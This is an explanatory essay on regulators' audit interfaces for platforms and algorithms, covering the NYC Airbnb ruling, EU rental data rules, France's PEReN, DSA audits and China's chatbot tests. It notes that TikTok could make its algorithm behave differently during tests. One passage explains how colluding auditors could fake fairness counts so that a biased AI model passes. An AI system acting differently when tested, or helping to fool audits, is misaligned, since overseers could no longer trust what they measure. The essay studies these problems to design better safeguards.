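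Companies can have a stronger constitutional claim than their customers, as New York City found. New York State bans most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days, and in July 2018 the city ordered booking services such as Airbnb to report on their hosts every month. *Fourth Amendment Limits NYC's Demands for Airbnb Customer Records*, on Eric Goldman's blog, puts the minimum fine at $1,500 for each listing a company failed to report properly. Even after the city made concessions, Airbnb could have faced fines of up to $360 million based on its 2015 activity. Complying with the law also threatened to halve Airbnb's bookings in the city, according to Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019).

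In January 2019 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, suspended the law while the case continued. Data Protection Report (2019) explains that the ruling rested on the companies' own privacy rights in their records, not those of hosts or guests. The judge objected most to the law's breadth. SDNY Blog's *Judge Engelmayer Enjoins on Fourth Amendment Grounds City Law Requiring Homesharing Platforms* quotes the comparison of the law to an identical subpoena sent to every booking service, every month, for ever. The city could collect the data without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

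The ruling was preliminary, and the city and Airbnb settled in 2020 after the city agreed to narrow its demand. The ruling is still a warning for anyone drafting a US law on audit interfaces. A law that made every lender send all its decisions every month would closely resemble New York's. A law that kept the connection open but allowed a test only when the watchdog had given reasons, such as complaints from two districts, would be easier to defend. So would one that let the lender ask a judge to review an order before complying. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance of such a review.

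The Los Angeles scooter ruling concerned a rider's rights. The court did not consider whether a scooter company could have refused to supply the data, so the ruling doesn't contradict any of this.

The EU has standardised the same kind of reporting. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1028* (2024), which has applied since 20 May 2026, a country that wants rental data from platforms has to set up a register of hosts and a single national entry point for the data. Each month the platform's computers send the following for every property, through an API that meets the Commission's specifications:

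- the number of nights it was let
- the number of guests each night and their countries of residence
- its address, its registration number and the web address of its listing.

The platform doesn't send hosts' names, because the authority already has them in the register. The authority may use the data only to enforce rules on registration and short-term lets, and normally has to delete it after 18 months. It may share the data with researchers once it has removed anything that identifies a host or a property. Small platforms with a monthly average of fewer than 4,250 listings report every quarter instead and may do so by hand.

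The regulation does not require a seal like Denmark's. It makes platforms responsible for sending complete and accurate data, but platforms rely on what hosts tell them. Platforms must also check random registration numbers against the official register, which they can do through an API. In these checks, the company sends the queries and a public authority answers them. Denmark has a similar arrangement for gambling, where companies query a state register of people who have asked to be barred from betting.

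So far, the main failures have been on the governments' side. Grosereanu reported in *Noi reguli pentru Airbnb și Booking* (November 2026) that Romania had not issued any registration numbers. Its economy ministry confirmed that neither the register nor the data system worked and that there was no launch date. This leaves Romania with less data than it might have had without the regulation, because platforms only have to report where a register and an entry point exist, and EU countries may not set their own reporting rules instead.

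Spain lost its national register the day before the rules began to apply, when the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia de 19 de mayo de 2026* (2026) partly upheld a challenge by the Valencian government. The law firm Garrigues explains that the state had no power to impose a register that overlapped with those of the regions. The court left the national entry point for data in place, according to Andersen's *Tribunal Supremo anula el procedimiento de registro único nacional* (2026). Ireland plans to require anyone who lets accommodation for more than 21 nights a year to register with the tourism authority, but McNally's *Letting law delay after lobbying by Airbnb* (2026) reported another postponement.

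A shared interface can save companies money once it works. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Kurzzeitvermietung-Datenaustausch-Gesetzes*, a German bill that would make the federal network regulator the single entry point for short-term rental data, estimates that platforms would save about €636,000 a year on data requests. They would save this money because the interface replaces requests from many authorities, so a lender with one supervisor would save less.

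### What a feed of records leaves out

A gambling vault can be separate from the betting website because the authority only copies finished files. An audit interface would need a closer connection, because the lender's own system has to score each invented applicant. A badly written test could slow that system down, and a hacker who stole the watchdog's access key could send it queries. The lender could reduce both risks by running a copy on a separate machine, but that would raise the same doubts as Ofcom's test servers. An audit interface is better for privacy because it can use invented applicants, while scooter and rental feeds always describe real people.

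The legal basis may also need more thought. Denmark's gambling vaults and the scooter feed in Los Angeles are conditions of a licence or permit, so a company that refuses to connect can lose its right to operate. Lenders usually need a licence too, but social networks usually don't, so a government that wanted a standing connection to one would have to require it by law, as New York tried to do.

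The other difference is in the questions each connection can answer.

| Industry | What the records can show | What would take a test |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | Whether a slot machine paid back the promised share of stakes | How a new version of the game will pay out |
| Algorithmic trading | Which program sold just before a price collapsed | What the program would do if prices fell twice as fast |
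| Shared scooters | How many rides started in a poor district | Whether the app would quote a higher price to the same rider on a newer phone |
| Short-term rentals | How many nights a flat was let | Whether the site would rank the flat lower if its host refused to offer discounts |

Gambling regulators can answer the question in their row because a laboratory can test the new version before anyone bets on it. In trading, the firm can run the test and the regulator can ask for the result. Regulators can't answer the last two questions from the scooter and rental feeds, because the authorities built them to manage pavements and housing, and neither includes the prices or rankings an app shows its users.

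## Who should hold the access

Denmark's gambling authority licenses bookmakers, reads their records and enforces the rules. If lending worked the same way, the lender's financial supervisor would send the invented applicants, decide whether the parity gap broke the law, and impose the penalty. This arrangement is simple, but it concentrates power in one body and requires that body to have staff who can design the test.

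Other bodies could do some or all of the work.

| Who holds the access | Independence | Technical skill | Legal power | Main risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Separate from the platform, but open to lobbying and political pressure | Strong on the industry, often weak on software | Can demand answers and punish | Using tests for political ends |
| Shared technical service | Separate from the platform, but often part of the government | High | Usually borrowed from a regulator | Ministers choosing what it tests |
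| Independent intermediary | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Depends on its budget | Whatever the law gives it | Leaks from a store of many companies' data |
| Vetted researchers | Separate from both, apart from their funding | High but uneven | Can request data, but not punish | Careless handling of personal data |
| Auditors hired by the platform | Dependent on the platform for fees | Strong on company procedures | The platform has to cooperate | Giving a bad system a clean report |

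### Regulators and shared technical services

The lender's supervisor knows which inputs the law allows and can demand repayment records. But it may need a specialist in testing algorithms only a few times a year, and the same may be true of the country's media regulator, privacy authority and equality body. France therefore set up a shared service in 2020, the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), whose data scientists and programmers work for all of them.

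PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* counts about 70 projects that year, three times as many as in 2021. PEReN built the media regulator a tool to check whether video-on-demand services promote French and European works, as the law requires, while allowing for personalised recommendations. It also helped the French rights ombudsman investigate possible discrimination by platforms' algorithms, and gave other authorities a shared scraping tool to use where they had the legal power.

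PEReN has the skill to run an audit interface but lacks the authority. In May 2025 its director, Nicolas Deffieux, told a French National Assembly inquiry into TikTok that its 30 staff were neither regulators nor investigators. Officials had asked whether it could create profiles of teenagers and measure what TikTok showed them. It knew how, but unlike consumer protection inspectors, it had no right to use false identities.

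PEReN had also applied for TikTok's research API in April 2024, to study hate speech. TikTok wanted proof that PEReN would not share its access with the rest of the government, and was still sending questions a year later. Google had been more helpful some years earlier, when it voluntarily let PEReN change the settings of its recommender system and watch the effect on what users saw.

Deffieux told the Assemblée nationale that an interface for testing TikTok's algorithm would be more useful than its internal data, which is hard to decipher. He also warned that TikTok could make the algorithm behave differently during tests.

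The French government's *Decree No 2025-856 of 27 August 2025* (2025) extended PEReN's rules on automatic data collection, which already applied to experiments, to research projects. The rules cover only publicly accessible data, so PEReN still needs a regulator's powers to test a system that the public can't see.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which opened in 2023, is part of the research service of the European Commission, which has those powers. ECAT lists inspections and technical tests of algorithms among its tasks. This arrangement gives the testers legal backing but little independence, because the Commission also investigates platforms, decides whether they broke the Digital Services Act, and fines them. Outsiders can't easily judge ECAT's contribution to a case because the Commission publishes little about its investigations.

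### Researchers and independent intermediaries

Vetted researchers are better placed to criticise both a platform and a government, and they publish their results. But by September 2026, nobody had received non-public data through the EU's legal route for researchers. Researchers choose questions that interest them and move on when a grant ends, so they are more likely to discover a new kind of harm than to test the same lender every month for five years.

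Ben Wagner and Lubos Kuklis proposed in 2021 that an independent "auditing intermediary" should instead verify platforms' data, because regulators often depend on figures that platforms supply about themselves. In the lender's case, the intermediary could compare last year's file of decisions with the letters that customers received, and send the supervisor only the verified totals, so the supervisor would not have to hold anyone's credit history.

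An intermediary could also run the paired test and report how many decisions changed. It would need a legal right to access the lender's systems, since a lender with something to hide would not agree to the test. It would also need funding from someone other than the companies it checks. Without both, it would resemble the reviewer in Meta's housing settlement, which was paid by Meta and relied on totals that Meta supplied.

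### Auditors that the platform pays

The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to pay for an outside audit every year, by a firm they choose. Before the first audit reports appeared, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned that traditional audit firms might replace ambitious ways of testing algorithms with standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines.

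Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined four of those first reports, covering August 2023 to June 2024. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. Both firms followed an international standard developed from financial auditing, under which auditors inspect documents, watch staff at work, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. The researchers compared how the firms had checked compliance with three rules.

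| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can choose how the feed recommends posts | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No adverts based on profiling for minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, with no figures | Accepted the age that users gave | Gave no opinion on protecting minors, because of a Commission investigation |
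| No adverts targeted with sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select it | Relied on contracts that assigned responsibility for the data | Tested whether software blocked banned keywords |

None of the reports described running simulated users for weeks to see what the algorithms did. A platform could pass the check used for Facebook's feed option even if choosing that option changed nothing. Even with keywords blocked, an advertiser can still reach people with an illness through their viewing habits. It is also risky to trust a platform's explanations. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok labelled 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented.

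KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence about TikTok and gave a negative conclusion, while EY made vaguer claims about YouTube and gave a positive one. Solarova and colleagues suggest that the verdicts may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' conduct. But the sample includes only two firms, so the difference may simply be that KPMG was stricter than EY. The firms may also have described further tests in confidential annexes. The researchers recommend automated test accounts, a method they develop themselves, but acknowledge that these accounts cannot check a company's security or management the way a traditional audit can.

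The second round of audits covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the 2026 reports on 1 December, when companies were still publishing them. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors a common standard, which the first round lacked.

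The 2026 reports also contain good evidence that a paid auditor can be tough. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But anyone can see whether a website asks for proof of age. An auditor who has to find a hidden fault in a ranking algorithm needs better access and more persistence, and can more easily avoid offending the client.

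Some figures in the new reports would be easy to test with an audit interface. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether it had missed any. A watchdog could upload 1,000 videos it had made with AI and count how many TikTok failed to label.

Reviews that companies pay for can be lenient or critical. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly, in a period when courts were ruling against several of its services. In 2020, auditors whom Facebook had hired to study its effect on civil rights were scathing. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and nothing obliged it to adopt any.

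A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the firm, setting the test and billing the platform. The firm would then have less reason to please the platform, although it might still hope to sell the platform other services.

### When an auditor works for the platform

Hiring several auditors does not necessarily solve the problem. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, from October 2026, shows that corrupting one or two of them, rather than most, can be enough to undermine the audit.

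If 20 consumer groups test the lender with their own members' details, they can combine their results without sharing anyone's finances. Each group needs to share only four numbers: the applications it sent from each side of the river and the approvals on each side. Adding up these counts gives the same parity gap as one large test, but averaging the groups' separate gaps would not, because some groups have far more members on one side than the other.

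But nobody can check the four numbers, so a group secretly working for the lender can invent them. The researchers tried this with 20 honest auditors and an AI model that flags toxic online comments. The model flagged 21% of comments that mentioned Christians and 44% of those that mentioned Muslims, a gap of 23 points, when the auditors' limit was five. When everyone reported once, two colluders brought the combined gap below the limit with invented counts no larger than the largest from an honest auditor.

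The defence, which checks each auditor's new figures against its own earlier ones, also limits each auditor to 300 queries a round. If *S* is the largest mismatch with an auditor's own past, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8, the new figures count with weight

1/(1 + *S*)².

A mismatch of three standard deviations cuts the weight to a sixteenth. This catches colluders who keep changing their lies to cancel out the latest honest results.

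The researchers then tested a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies, with between one and 19 colluders alongside the 20 honest auditors. The colluders made an unfair model pass in 97% of the audits without the defence and in 3% with it. The defence failed only on the model with the smallest gap, which was little more than a point over the limit.

These results assume that the colluders do not coordinate and that the platform answers every auditor as it would an ordinary user. The colluders also adjust their lies each round, and the defence looks much weaker against one who repeats the same lie. Honest results vary by chance, so the formula typically gives them about a fifth of their full weight. A colluder who invents the same figures every round looks unusually consistent, so keeps about four fifths. By a rough calculation, one such colluder could shrink the 23-point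 gap on toxic comments to about four points, which would pass. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* acknowledges that such colluders can evade detectors of this general kind, but argues that they give up the ability to respond to honest results.

When the applicants are invented, no one's privacy is at stake, so a simpler check is possible. The watchdog can require each auditor to hand over its queries, then resend a random sample itself and compare the answers.

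### Capture, small budgets and leaks

Giving the state the access avoids dependence on the platform's fees but creates other problems, including capture. A captured regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, perhaps because its staff hope to work there. Although an audit interface makes the measurement more objective, a captured supervisor could still protect the lender without falsifying its results, by testing a different lender or setting the legal limit at ten points.

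Ministers can also steer PEReN's work, because three of them approve its programme each year. A government that disliked an investigation could leave it out of the programme without saying why. In 2023 PEReN had no budget line of its own, and the economy ministry's directorate for business paid its staff and running costs. At the hearing, members of the Assemblée nationale learned of studies they had not known existed. Deffieux favoured publishing more, but the authority that orders a study has a say in whether it stays confidential.

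Small budgets can have the same effect as capture, even if nobody intends it. Deffieux said that PEReN could meet the demand and had never refused a project that its partners considered highly strategic, but it did turn down others. A team of 30 could not continuously test every large platform, lender and employer in France. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by having the Commission charge very large platforms a yearly supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Because the fee is set by law, a platform cannot use the threat of hiring someone else as leverage.

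The risk of leaks is a serious objection to a central watchdog, which would hold material from many competitors. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises financial markets, and stole companies' unpublished results. The agency later alleged that traders made more than $4 million from them. A watchdog with query logs from every large lender would be a similar target. It could limit the damage from a breach by storing each lender's log separately and deleting the scores once any appeal was over.

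### Pressure on lawful speech

China is the clearest example of a state using test queries for censorship. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard requires a company to keep at least 500 test questions that its chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

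Officials also run tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was sending batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

This is technically the same procedure as the test of the lender, with a set of inputs, a rule for judging the answers and a pass mark, but the law behind it is different. A government that already punishes criticism can censor without an audit interface, but having one lets it check thousands of answers in an afternoon to see whether a company has obeyed. A democracy that builds an interface for good reasons also leaves it to later governments, which may use it for other purposes.

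The US government accuses the EU of something similar. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a report that called the Digital Services Act a foreign censorship threat. It cited a Commission workshop exercise that, according to the committee, treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the act. The others worked for organisations that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation, so leaving tests to outsiders does not keep the testing out of politics.

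The Commission condemned the travel bans and rejected the charge. It replied that the act does not define what speech is illegal or require platforms to remove lawful posts, and that the EU may set rules for companies that operate in its market.

The Commission is right about the text of the act, and its fine against X was not for refusing to delete posts. But its reply does not address indirect pressure. The act also requires very large platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse", which lawful posts can create, and a platform that fears a heavy fine may remove more than it has to. This is still very different from China's list of forbidden answers, since platforms choose their own measures and can challenge a decision in court.

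Test queries could increase that pressure. If a regulator sent a platform 1,000 lawful but inflammatory posts and asked how far its algorithm would spread them, the platform could guess what the regulator wanted without receiving an order. But the same interface can protect speech if the regulator publishes how many lawful posts a platform wrongly removes.

### Which safeguards would help

A purpose limit restricts a watchdog to certain uses of its access. It works well for the lender, because a mandate to "test whether the system discriminates by ethnic origin" leaves little room for other uses. A mandate to "test whether the platform reduces risks to civic discourse" is much broader. China's tests also have a stated purpose, so how well a limit works depends on the law that sets it. For social media, a legislature could let the watchdog test whether a feed treats left-wing and right-wing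 users alike, but forbid it to score posts by the opinion they express of the government.

Published query logs would let outsiders see whether the watchdog had kept to its purpose. Publishing the queries too early would help the platform prepare, as Meta did in Japan. The watchdog could publish a cryptographic digest of its queries on the day of the test and the queries themselves a year later, so that anyone could check that it had not removed embarrassing ones. It should leave out the individual scores, to protect the model. The logs would not reveal a test that the watchdog had decided not to run.

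Court review lets the platform object before a test goes ahead. A judge can ask for evidence of a problem and strike out unrelated questions. But a judge who hears only from the watchdog may approve almost everything, and a hearing with both sides warns the platform that a test is coming. Routine tests of a lender could go ahead under a general authorisation, with a right to appeal afterwards. Tests of political content should require a judge's approval in advance, because users whose lawful posts disappear may never learn why and cannot appeal. Court review depends on courts that can rule against the government.

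A supervisor that has spent a year accusing the lender may be tempted to choose the measure that shows the largest gap. Having a separate technical service run the tests would remove that temptation. The service could settle on its method before seeing any results and send the same report to the supervisor and the lender. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute, recommends a different kind of separation, with an independent EU agency enforcing the Digital Services Act instead of the Commission. That would make enforcement more independent of politics, but the new agency might still both test and punish.

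Separation also has a drawback, as PEReN found when it spent a year answering TikTok's questions. A technical service needs a regulator that will order access on its behalf within days, and the law has to specify what happens if the regulator refuses.
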